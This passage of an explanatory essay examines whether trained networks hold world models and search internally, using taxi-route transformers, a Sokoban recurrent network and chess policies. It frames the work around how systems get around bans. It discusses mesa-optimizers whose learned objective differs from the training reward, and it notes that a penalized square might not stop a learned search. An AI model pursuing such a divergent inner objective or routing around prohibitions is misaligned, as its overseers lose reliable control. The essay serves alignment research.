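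The result holds for almost all environments, except finely balanced ones, but its conditions are strict. The agent has to adapt to interventions on every variable in the environment, and its decision can't affect the environment on which its success depends. The closed-street example doesn't meet the second condition, because driving to B changes which streets the robot can take next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs.

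Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, did extend the approach to decisions with many steps, although they changed the goals and kept the environment fixed. Their agents pursue goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in order, and succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. If an action really leads to a particular state with probability $P$, then the estimate $\hat{P}$ that an observer can recover from the policy satisfies

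$$\big|\hat{P} - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and goals with up to 201 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.05 for an optimal agent and about 0.07 for one that succeeds half as often. In contrast, an agent whose goals depend only on the result of its next action can be optimal without a model, and an observer can recover nothing about the transitions from it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

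In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate transition probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They point out that adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than adapting to a new goal, because the agent may need to know which of two related variables causes the other. A system that follows many kinds of instruction may therefore do badly when a street is closed.

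Neither theorem proves that an agent searches. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their result concerns whether the policy encodes a model, not whether the agent uses it to plan. For example, the town has 64 possible combinations of open and closed streets and five junctions where the robot has to choose, so a lookup table with 320 entries could list the best turn in every case. An observer could reconstruct the map from the table, but the robot would only look up the answer. With 40 streets there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations, which makes some computation at run time much more plausible than a complete table. But a network could also generalize from a smaller set of cases without searching. Finding out whether it searches requires looking inside the network or testing it on cases unlike those in its training.

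### When stored responses are enough

Of the six possible closures in the town, only B–G makes the robot recompute anything, because it leaves the first step available but removes a later one that the robot needs. If S–A closes, there is no way to reach G. If A–C, C–D or D–G closes, the usual route is still open. If A–B closes and the robot can tell that this choice is unavailable, it can take the next choice on its stored list, which is C.

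When a ban blocks the system's next action, switching to its second-ranked action will often get around the ban. This fails if both actions depend on the same blocked step, as in Tolman and Honzik's maze when the block was on the stretch shared by both paths. A test can't distinguish a stored ranking from a plan if the second choice happens to be the best permitted one.

A learned workaround can also be enough, if training included many bans and the network receives a list of the current ones as input. The agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem may work this way, since they receive the change as an input and the theorem doesn't specify how they turn it into a decision. If training covered every closure of a single street, closing B–G would not be a novel prohibition, even if the robot had never driven in that town. Closing two streets together might still be novel, and so might a rule that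 allows robots on B–G only after dark. Researchers have tested trained route-planners for this kind of generalization by closing streets on their maps.

Training could also produce a general habit of trying something else. Suppose the robot remembers which streets it has used on this trip and prefers ones it hasn't. It goes from A to B, finds the barrier, returns to A and takes C. It reaches G after six streets, whereas a planner that knew of the closure would use four. The habit works for barriers the robot has never encountered and doesn't require it to predict where C leads. Many rodents similarly tend to choose a different arm of a maze on their next visit, even without a reward for doing so.

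Trial and error can also replace foresight, provided that the system keeps learning. Suppose the closed-street robot updates its stored values as it drives. Each trip to B moves the value of that choice a tenth of the remaining distance to −4. The value is about −2.94 after six trips and −3.04 after the seventh, so the robot then takes C. This calculation holds the value of B fixed at −3, although in practice that would fall as well. A trained network with fixed weights can't learn this way, but a program that lets an agent make repeated attempts can keep a record of what failed and show it to the network.

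Many animals seem to rely at least partly on trial and error to get around barriers. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* recounts how the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler placed something a dog badly wanted just behind a small wire fence, and the dog kept pushing against the fence though it could have walked around it. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* reviews such tests and finds that animals often improve over repeated trials. An average over many trials can therefore hide an animal's early failures.

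How quickly a system relearns depends on what it has stored. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* describes simulated agents that learned where to find a reward and avoid a punishment before the experimenters switched the two. Each agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated values. When only the part choosing actions used a successor representation, 148 of 500 runs hit a limit on steps before the agent had reached the new reward 20 times, compared with none when only the part estimating values used one.

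Trial and error and the habit of trying alternatives both depend on attempts that visibly fail and do little harm. The barrier on B–G stops the robot, which can then turn back. If there is only a sign forbidding robots on B–G, a robot that ignores it still reaches G in the usual three streets and has no failure to learn from. If the rule prohibits sending customers' data to outsiders, the first attempt already does the harm. To get around a rule like this without first breaking it, a system has to predict which of its options the rule covers, unless it already has a learned response that happens to be allowed.

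## Route-planning networks tested with closed streets

An experiment on networks that learned to give directions in Manhattan closely resembles the closed-street problem. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on taxi routes and then forced the networks to make some turns. All three networks did well on ordinary trips, but two of them failed on almost every trip when as few as one turn in ten was forced.

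### Training on taxi routes

The trips used pickup and dropoff points from real taxi rides in early 2014. Each training example contained a start, a destination, a list of compass directions such as N or SW, and a marker for the end of the trip. The networks learned to predict the next item in the list. The training data included no map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

Vafa and colleagues built the routes in three ways and trained a separate network on each.

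| Training routes | How they were built | Number of trips | Parameters in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | The shortest route for each ride | 2.9 million | 89 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | The shortest route after adding random delays to the streets, with 50 different sets of delays | 31 million | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | Random turns from a random starting point | 91 million | 1.5 billion |

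For start–destination pairs not in training, between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid, meaning they reached the destination by legal turns. The first network found the shortest path 97% of the time. It produced each turn in a single forward pass, so this is successful amortized optimization, unless the network was searching inside the pass.

### What happened when turns were forced

Before each turn, the experimenters overrode the network's choice with a fixed probability. In a *random detour*, they picked one of the legal turns at random. In an *adversarial detour*, they picked the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability. They made sure the destination was still reachable after every detour. The table gives the percentage of trips that were valid.

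| Type of detour | Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

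The standard errors are as large as 5 percentage points, which corresponds to about 100 trips per figure, so small differences between cells could be due to chance.

For the network trained on shortest paths, a single forced detour was usually enough to make a trip fail. Its trips averaged about 38 turns, so if each turn has a 1% chance of being replaced by a detour, about 32% of trips include at least one. Adversarial detours at that rate lowered the share of valid trips by 33 percentage points, so nearly every trip with a detour must have failed.

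The network trained on random walks did much better, probably because of the kind of route it was trained on. A shortest path never includes a wrong turn, so the first forced turn gives a network trained on shortest paths a history unlike any in training. Random walks are full of turns that lead away from the destination. Size and amount of training data don't explain the difference, because the network trained on noisy shortest paths was just as large and processed more data in total, going through its routes five times instead of once. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. When a random legal move was substituted 10% of the time, a network trained on championship games completed only 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for one trained on artificially generated games.

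The taxi experiment overrode single turns rather than closing streets, so the same street could be open again the next time the taxi reached it. This makes the test easier than the parcel robot's problem in an important way, because closing B–G made the robot's stored values wrong at junctions further back, whereas a forced turn leaves every stored value correct. A table listing the best turn for every combination of current intersection and destination would have about 21 million entries and would handle any forced turn without search. The networks' failures therefore show that they had not learned the equivalent of such a table, but one can't conclude from their successes that they search.

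### Why Vafa and colleagues called the maps incoherent

A network can make legal turns almost all the time and still track its location poorly. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that continues until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 spaces high, a program that picks columns at random without using any information about the board makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

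They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. The network trained on random walks passed this test, called *sequence compression*, in 50% of the sampled cases, and the other two networks passed in 10% or less. A second test measured whether a network could tell different situations apart. The random-walk network identified essentially all continuations possible in one situation but not the other, while the shortest-path network identified 20%.

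The researchers also drew the map that each network's directions implied. They sampled 6,400 pairs of starting points and destinations, had the network generate a route for each, and used an algorithm to trace the routes over Manhattan's real intersections. The algorithm drew the real street if a turn matched one, and otherwise added a street, choosing the endpoint that let the most subsequent turns make sense. It allowed only one street in each direction from an intersection and limited street length (to half a mile in the main version).

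Even the random-walk network's map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have to pass above other streets. In one version, the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes onto any map that obeyed its rules. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers randomly changed directions in correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

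The check rules out random errors but not systematic ones. If a network has an accurate map but mistakes intersection A for intersection B, it will choose a turn that exists at B. If that turn doesn't exist at A, the algorithm will draw a false street there.

### Looking for the map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas argued in *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) that this is roughly what happens. They examined the random-walk network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. To find the pattern for an intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits to it and subtracted the average over all intersections. Using these patterns, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new trips.

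To test whether the network uses the pattern they could read, the researchers also edited it. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's pattern and added the second's. The network then chose the correct move for the second intersection in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used the patterns of random intersections.

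For streets, the researchers trained *probes*, simple functions that read information from activations, to predict which intersection each legal move would lead to. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training. In another test, the researchers inserted an intersection's pattern, gave the network a move, and measured which of 4,516 candidate intersections' patterns grew most afterward. For 76.6% of streets, it was the pattern for the correct next intersection.

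This is good evidence that the network has a fairly accurate transition model and uses it to track the taxi's position, but much weaker evidence that it uses the model to compare routes. Beckmann and colleagues found a simpler mechanism for choosing a turn, in which the pattern for the current intersection favours legal moves and a "goal compass" favours moves towards the destination. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of 18- to 32-move trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%.

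A compass of this kind is a heuristic that works well on Manhattan's grid but can point at a closed street. Other parts of the network could still be searching, but the routes don't look as if they were chosen for being shortest. On trips between points 10 to 25 moves apart, completed routes averaged 3.7 times the length of the shortest path, as one might expect after training on random walks. Adjusting one direction in the activations reduced this to 1.26 times, although slightly fewer trips then reached the destination.

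### What the reanalysis says about detours

Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk network succeeded on about 63% of trips in the hardest test, which used adversarial detours 75% of the time. The original study had reported 51%, from far fewer trips. In a run of 10,000 trips, 25.6% ended with an illegal move and 10.7% stopped in the wrong place. Most of the failures look like mistakes about position, because a driver who knew the streets but couldn't plan would more likely wander or run out of time than try to turn where there is no street.

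The researchers trace these mistakes to overlap between the patterns. The network has to fit patterns for thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, so the pattern for one intersection partly activates others. Usually the correct pattern is strong enough that this doesn't matter. Even when it isn't, the network often mistakes the intersection for one with the same legal moves, so its next turn is still legal and it can recover its position from earlier turns.

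A single forced turn weakened the correct pattern no more than a turn the network chose itself, but repeated forcing weakened it by keeping the taxi far from its destination late in the trip. About 32% of the situations in the detour test came after at least 40 moves with at least 20 still to go, compared with 0.4% in ordinary trips. The map reconstruction had a similar problem, because its start–destination pairs were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training.

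The sequence-compression test also seems to measure something other than the map. The researchers examined 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair the network had correctly placed both routes at the same intersection, yet 94 pairs failed the test. When the researchers moved the destination farther away without changing the routes, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

To test whether lost position fully explained the failed detours, the researchers added the correct intersection's pattern after every move. Success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, which removed only about a quarter of the failures. The remaining failures may have another cause, or the edit may not have fully restored the network's representation of its position, since it acted on one layer at a fixed strength.

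The original verdict seems more accurate for the other two networks. Averaged patterns reliably identified only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17% in the noisy one, and both networks failed almost every trip in the hardest detour test. Some of the difference may come from the method, because a trained probe read positions in the shortest-path network much better than averaged patterns did, but probes for its streets were still right only 23.5% of the time.

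### Why the cause of the failure matters

In the six-street town, a robot with an accurate map and a robot with a wrong one can behave identically. Suppose the first knows that B–G is closed but always takes the open street that points most directly towards G. The second compares routes before every move, but its map shows B–G as open, and it never corrects the map when it meets the barrier. Both go back and forth between A and B, as the robot with stored values did.

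Correcting the second robot's map would be enough to make it take the route through C. It could then get around any other closure shown on the map, including ones it had never encountered. The first robot already has the right map, so it needs a way to compare routes, or training on enough closures to learn the detours. To predict how a system will respond to a new ban, we therefore need to know which fault it has. If it searches with a poor map, better information could suddenly make it good at getting around bans.

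### Training a network to predict its own next state

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the map through training. A transformer can look back at every earlier turn, so ordinary training does little to make it keep a compact summary of where it is. In next-latent prediction, a second, smaller network receives the transformer's current internal state and the next turn, and predicts the transformer's next internal state. Training both networks to make this prediction accurate encourages the transformer to keep everything it needs in its current state.

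On the taxi task, Teoh and colleagues had the transformer give directions by itself, one forward pass per turn, so any improvement came without an explicit search. The smaller network is a kind of transition model, which a planner could in principle use to try out routes, but they did not use it this way.

They used the random-walk routes but changed several other things:

- Their transformer had 48 layers, four times as many as the smaller network in the original study. The original random-walk network also had 48 layers, but each was about four times as wide.
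- They trained for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first.
- They tested only pairs of points at most 50 moves apart, where the original study had allowed up to 100. Their reason was that random walks don't teach a network to find short routes, so distant pairs would test long-range planning as well as the map.

The 2026 revision of the paper gives these results for four ways of training the same transformer.

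| Training method | Valid ordinary trips | Sequence compression | Valid trips with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next turn | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Also predict later turns separately | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Also predict later turns jointly | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next-latent prediction | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Ordinary training reached 85%, compared with 74% in the original study, but the shorter trips and longer training make it hard to say why. Next-latent prediction added 10 points. But predicting later turns separately did equally well on detours, so the gain doesn't depend on predicting internal states.

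The advantage also nearly disappeared when Beckmann and colleagues tested two of these networks with adversarial detours, again forcing 75% of turns. The network trained with next-latent prediction succeeded on 78.5% of trips, and the one with ordinary training succeeded on 77.5%. Their probes read streets much more accurately from the first network (94.8% compared with 81.9%), so a much better map, at least as the probes measured it, made almost no difference to success on the hardest detours.

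Better training can therefore make most forced detours succeed without explicit search. The same may not be true of closed streets, because a policy can pass the forced-turn test if it knows a good turn from every intersection. Another task in the same paper is closer to the closed-street case. The network reads a list of links in a small, newly generated graph with several arms leading out from a centre, and must write the path from the centre to the end of one arm. It must choose the right arm at the first step. Networks trained only to predict the next item do badly, while those trained with next-latent prediction solved nearly all cases in graphs with two, five and seven arms.

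Each graph is new, so the network can't have stored the answer and must compute it from the list of links. A list of open streets would pose a similar problem. But in these graphs only one path leads to the target, and the network could find it by following links back from the target, without comparing alternatives. The result shows that training can produce useful run-time computation, though not necessarily search.

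### An experiment that would separate a bad map from missing search

None of the three papers runs a planner on the map inside a network. Doing so would show whether the map is good enough to route around a closure. The experiment would need real closures that last for the whole trip and a network that receives them as input, since the existing networks cannot detect that a street is closed.

Researchers could train a network on trips that begin with a list of closed streets, never closing certain streets during training. They would then test it with one of those streets closed, choosing trips on which the best detour leaves the usual route several intersections before the closure. They would read out the network's map of the changed city from its activations and give that map to an ordinary shortest-path program. The program and the network would attempt the same trips.

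| Program using the network's map | Network on its own | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives | Fails | The map is good enough, but the network doesn't search it or loses its position |
| Fails | Fails | The map is wrong, and the network may or may not search |
| Arrives | Arrives | The network searches or has learned a general workaround |
| Fails | Arrives | The researchers misread the map |

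In the first case, they could repeat the trips while reinforcing the correct position, as Beckmann and colleagues did. If the network still failed, the best explanation would be that it does not search.

A fair comparison would require a very accurate map. At 89.2% accuracy per street, a route of 30 streets would be free of errors only about 3% of the time if the errors were independent. The program should therefore be allowed to remove a street from its map and plan again when a turn proves impossible.

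If both kinds of network reach the destination, the researchers could remove a street from the network's internal map while the input list still shows it as open. A network that searches its map should then choose a different turn several intersections before the missing street, much as a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban replans around new walls. A network that has only learned to react to the list should keep to its original route.

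## A Sokoban network that replans inside its own activations

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. Researchers trained a network on this puzzle without giving it a transition model or a search routine. Others later examined such networks and found routes for the boxes in the activations. The networks erase routes that run into walls and replace them with others.

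### The DRC network

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the design, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The version that later researchers examined has three recurrent layers, which keep their values from one move to the next. Each layer stores 32 *channels*, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. The layers update these numbers with *kernels*, small tables of weights used to compute a square's new value from the old values at that square and its eight neighbours. A kernel uses the same weights at every square, so what the network learns about pushing boxes in one corner also applies in the others.

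Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times. These three internal ticks give it nine layers of computation in sequence. The channels keep their values between moves, so the network can continue building a plan over several moves.

The standard levels are 10 by 10 grids with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. In the most closely studied version, the network earned 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. It learned from these rewards alone, using a model-free method.

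The taxi networks had to store a map of Manhattan in their weights, and their input did not show which streets were closed. The DRC receives the whole board as input before every move, so its weights need to encode how boxes and walls behave but not where they are.

### Signs of planning in its behaviour

Guez and colleagues judged planning by a system's behavior, arguing that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to compute. The DRC solved 99% of test levels, compared with 56% to 84% for three networks with the structure of a planning algorithm built in. It had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the experimenters held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, giving the network more computation on the same board, it solved about 5% more of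 the medium-difficulty levels.

A DRC can also gain computing time without forced thinking steps. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowered its score. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it often stood still where it would otherwise have walked in a circle.

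One would expect all of this from a planner, but extra computation can also help a network that never compares alternatives, as the adaptive policies of Salla and Stepputtis may show. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out whether it was comparing alternatives.

### How a route forms

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of one trained DRC by hand. Fifty-nine of them store intended moves, and the paper calls these *path channels*. For example, a high value at a square in a "box-right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Twenty path channels represent pushes, ten represent the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark targets and other objects, eight pick out the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

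Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later push until the agent has made the earlier one.

The network builds a route from both ends. Kernels that read the board raise the activations of a few squares near each box and each target, and other kernels then extend these short segments. In a box-right channel, the forward kernel passes activation from each square to the one on its right, which is where a box would land after a push to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues regard this kernel as part of a learned transition model because it encodes the result of the action. A backward kernel passes activation from the target towards the box. When the two segments meet, the network has a complete route.

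Other kernels let a route turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These have smaller weights than the kernels for going straight, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Negative contributions from walls and targets stop the route from growing too far.

The researchers simplify the value $h$ of a channel at one square to

$$h \approx o \cdot \tanh(\mu + i\,j)$$

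where $\mu$ is a constant. The layer computes $i$, $j$ and $o$, which engineers call gates, by applying kernels to the board, to another layer's values and to its own earlier ones. The gates $i$ and $o$ lie between −1 and 1, so a stored value can become negative. The gate $j$ lies between 0 and 1, and when it is close to 0, it shuts out the new contribution $i$. The full formula also carries over an older memory. Replacing that memory with its average lowered performance by about 21%, whereas doing the same to $i$, $j$, $o$ or $h$ left no level solved.

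### How a dead end erases a route

The kernels that extend a route can also remove it. A wall puts a negative value at the end of the route, and the kernels pass this value back along the squares that led there.

Suppose a planned route pushes a box right through squares 1 to 4, but the next square is a wall. The route has a strength of 1 at each square, and the wall has a value of −3. At each tick, a square's new value is the average of its own value and that of the next square along. A rival route that starts by pushing the box down has a strength of 0.6 at square 1. (The numbers are invented, and this rule is much simpler than the network's.)

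| Tick | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.75 | −2.75 |
| 5 | 0.25 | −1 | −2.25 | −2.88 |

At tick 5, the strength at square 1 drops below 0.6 and the plan switches to the downward route, before the agent has pushed the box. The effect of the wall reaches the fork in time to change the route, unlike in the six-street town, where the robot's stored values at A never changed.

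Taufeeque and colleagues traced one case on a 20 by 20 level. A route growing backwards from the target reached a fork where it could go straight or turn. It went straight, met a wall, turned and ran into a second wall. The negative value from the second wall spread back and weakened the route at the fork. The other branch then became active and joined the segment coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values near the second wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall.

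The researchers repeated this test on 512 levels, using moments when a planned square lost more than half its strength in one step after a neighbouring square became negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as choosing between rival routes.

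The network makes that choice by suppressing the alternatives at each square. The short-term channel for one direction reduces the values in the channels for the other directions, so a small lead grows until only one direction is left. On a level with two equally good routes, the network quickly settled on one, but both routes stayed active after the researchers removed the kernels linking the two directions.

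This procedure resembles backtracking, in which a program extends a partial solution until it gets stuck, undoes its steps back to the most recent choice with an untried option, and continues from there. In the DRC, the alternative becomes active once the stronger route has faded, and the network doesn't appear to keep a list of untried options.

### Evidence that the routes control the agent

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the path channels by clearing their stored values at every step and letting the network recompute them from the current observation. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Clearing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The network presumably solves some levels without its stored routes because it can rebuild a short route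 within a single move.

The researchers also edited channels to change the agent's next action. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, had similar channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of suppression.

Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers fix a failure on boards much larger than those in training. Routes on these boards faded after 10 to 15 squares, because training had made the kernels strong enough only for short distances. Scaling up the weights of the kernels that maintain the routes allowed the network to solve a 40 by 40 version of the backtracking level. The scaling factor is 1.4 in the main text but 1.2 in an appendix. The appendix also describes a network scaled by 1.4 that got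 stuck in a loop, so 1.2 is probably correct. The researchers also had to replace the network's final layers, which accept only 10 by 10 boards, with a small probe that reads off the next move.

This is good evidence that the network learned a procedure instead of a collection of answers for small boards. However, the demonstration used handmade levels. Even with the repair, routes fade on much larger boards, and stronger scaling can prevent the network from backtracking.

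### Walls that appear during a level

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had reached similar conclusions about a DRC they trained themselves. They used probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. At the third layer, the probes' F1 scores for the four directions were between 0.81 and 0.88, where 1 means no errors. Probes given only the raw contents of the same square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

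To check that these plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them on levels with a short route and a long one. They marked the squares of the short route as "never", using the pattern their probes had learned, and added the correct direction to the first square of the long route. When they made these edits at the third layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of attempts when the choice concerned its own path, and in 80.6% when it concerned a box's path. Random patterns succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

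Marking squares as "never" inside the network is close to banning the agent from them. But it doesn't quite test rerouting, because the researchers also pointed the agent towards the long route. They drew 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to make 200, so the percentages are based on fewer distinct situations than the number of levels suggests.

Extra thinking steps improved the plans that the probes decoded. Bush and colleagues also built levels in which the obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks a corridor that has another box and target at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. This pattern suggests that the network builds a route back from the far end of the corridor and can't detect the conflict until the route reaches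 the entrance.

In the cases most relevant to bans, which are in an appendix, Bush and colleagues added a wall during play to block the route that the network had planned. In one case, the network planned to push a box straight down to its target. A wall appeared after the first step, and over the next few steps the plan changed to pushing the box left, down and then right. The new plan began with a different push, so the network didn't have to run into the wall before finding a detour. It hadn't trained on levels where walls appear partway through.

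The plan changed in all five such cases. The researchers designed the levels by hand to illustrate the behaviour, so this is not a measured success rate. They show the plans over the first six steps but don't report how often the network fails to adjust or whether the agent finished these levels.

The reverse experiment worked less well. When the researchers removed a wall to open a better route, the network missed it in two of five cases. They suggest it may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. This fits the mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues later described, in which a finished route suppresses competing routes. A new wall breaks the existing route, so another can replace it, but removing a wall leaves the old route as strong as before. A planner that compared all available routes at every step would have switched to the better one.

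### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. "Agentic" distinguishes it from an earlier example, transformers that appeared to fit linear regressions internally but took no actions. They argue that the DRC has the parts of a search algorithm: channels that represent what will happen on each square, extension kernels that supply a transition model, and route strengths that serve as values for choosing between routes. Sokoban also has the variety of situations that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour search.

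The learned value differs from the training reward. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, but the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length. The network usually picks the shorter route because routes grow at a limited speed, so shorter ones tend to connect first. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one.

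They describe the difference from the reward as benign, which seems fair for ordinary levels, but it could matter for a ban. A successor representation can respond to a fine on a street but not to a barrier. The DRC appears to have the opposite weakness, since a wall breaks a route, but nothing in the mechanism described so far would weaken a route for crossing a penalized square.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, had instead concluded with low confidence that the DRC didn't search. The definition they used required selecting the plan with the highest value, and they had found no representation of each plan's value and no sign that the network held several plans at once. The number of thinking steps the network needed for a level was unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search program, had to examine.

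The 2025 work partly answers this objection. It found two routes for the same box active together and a mechanism that chooses between them. The evidence that the network represents an objective is weaker. A route's strength mostly reflects whether it connects a box to a target without hitting an obstacle, and how quickly the kernels have built it up. The comparison between routes is also uneven, because the suppression favours some directions over others. Slightly changing an obstacle or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

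On balance, the network searches in the sense used here, because it generates alternative routes, rejects those that fail and selects among the rest. Calling it a mesa-optimizer is reasonable if an objective can be as simple as "connect each box to a target". It does not look for the highest-scoring plan, so when something blocks its route, the replacement may not be the best one still available.

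### How far the finding extends

The DRC has about 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than any of the taxi networks. Its design also suits Sokoban unusually well. Each channel has the same layout as the board, so a kernel can represent a push by shifting activation one square, and boxes and targets are obvious places to start a route. A network that writes emails has no such grid, and these experiments don't show that it would learn a comparable procedure. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without recurrent layers, also trained on Sokoban, and preliminary probe results from a simplified version of Pac-Man.

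Even in Sokoban, the learned search is less thorough than a handwritten one. In tests by Guez and colleagues, a larger DRC solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes. A tree-search program guided by a small DRC solved 94% but took 10 hours. The account of the mechanism is also incomplete. For example, it doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another.

These experiments are a limited guide to how the network would respond to bans, mainly because every obstacle in them was a wall. The network had never seen a wall appear during play, but it had seen walls in every training level and had learned kernels that give them negative values. Suppose someone painted one floor square yellow and forbade the agent to push boxes across it. Unless the network happened to treat yellow like a wall, the square would add no negative value to the route, and the network could plan to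 push a box over it even if its search worked perfectly.

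## Chess networks that look ahead and then ignore the result

A chess network can play with or without a search program, so researchers can directly measure what search adds to a strong learned policy. They have also looked inside one such network, the policy of the program Leela Chess Zero, and found that it looks ahead within a single forward pass. However, its middle layers sometimes contain a winning move that it doesn't play.

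### Playing strength with and without search

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should take, on average, this share of the points:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela, an open-source program with a similar design. They also tested the programs on 10,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess.

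| Program | How it chose a move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy output, one forward pass | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value output only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Tree search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy output, one forward pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value output only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Tree search, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

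Search raised AlphaZero's rating by 693 Elo points and Leela's by 566. With search, each program should therefore score more than 95% against its own policy playing without search.

Ruoss and colleagues also tried to train a network to reproduce the results of search without searching. They had Stockfish, the strongest chess program at the time, score every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, and trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the 15.3 billion scores. The program plays the move that the network scores highest. Like Q-learning, this counts as amortized optimization even though it compares actions. The transformer had a tournament rating of 2299 and solved 95.4% of the puzzles it was tested on, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. Stockfish had a rating of 2711 when given the same thinking time it had used to produce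 the scores.

The same transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. That figure needs some caution because ratings from different groups of players aren't comparable and the program had some help from search. When several moves all looked certain to win, it tended to switch between plans and sometimes failed to finish the game, so Ruoss and colleagues had it use Stockfish in such positions.

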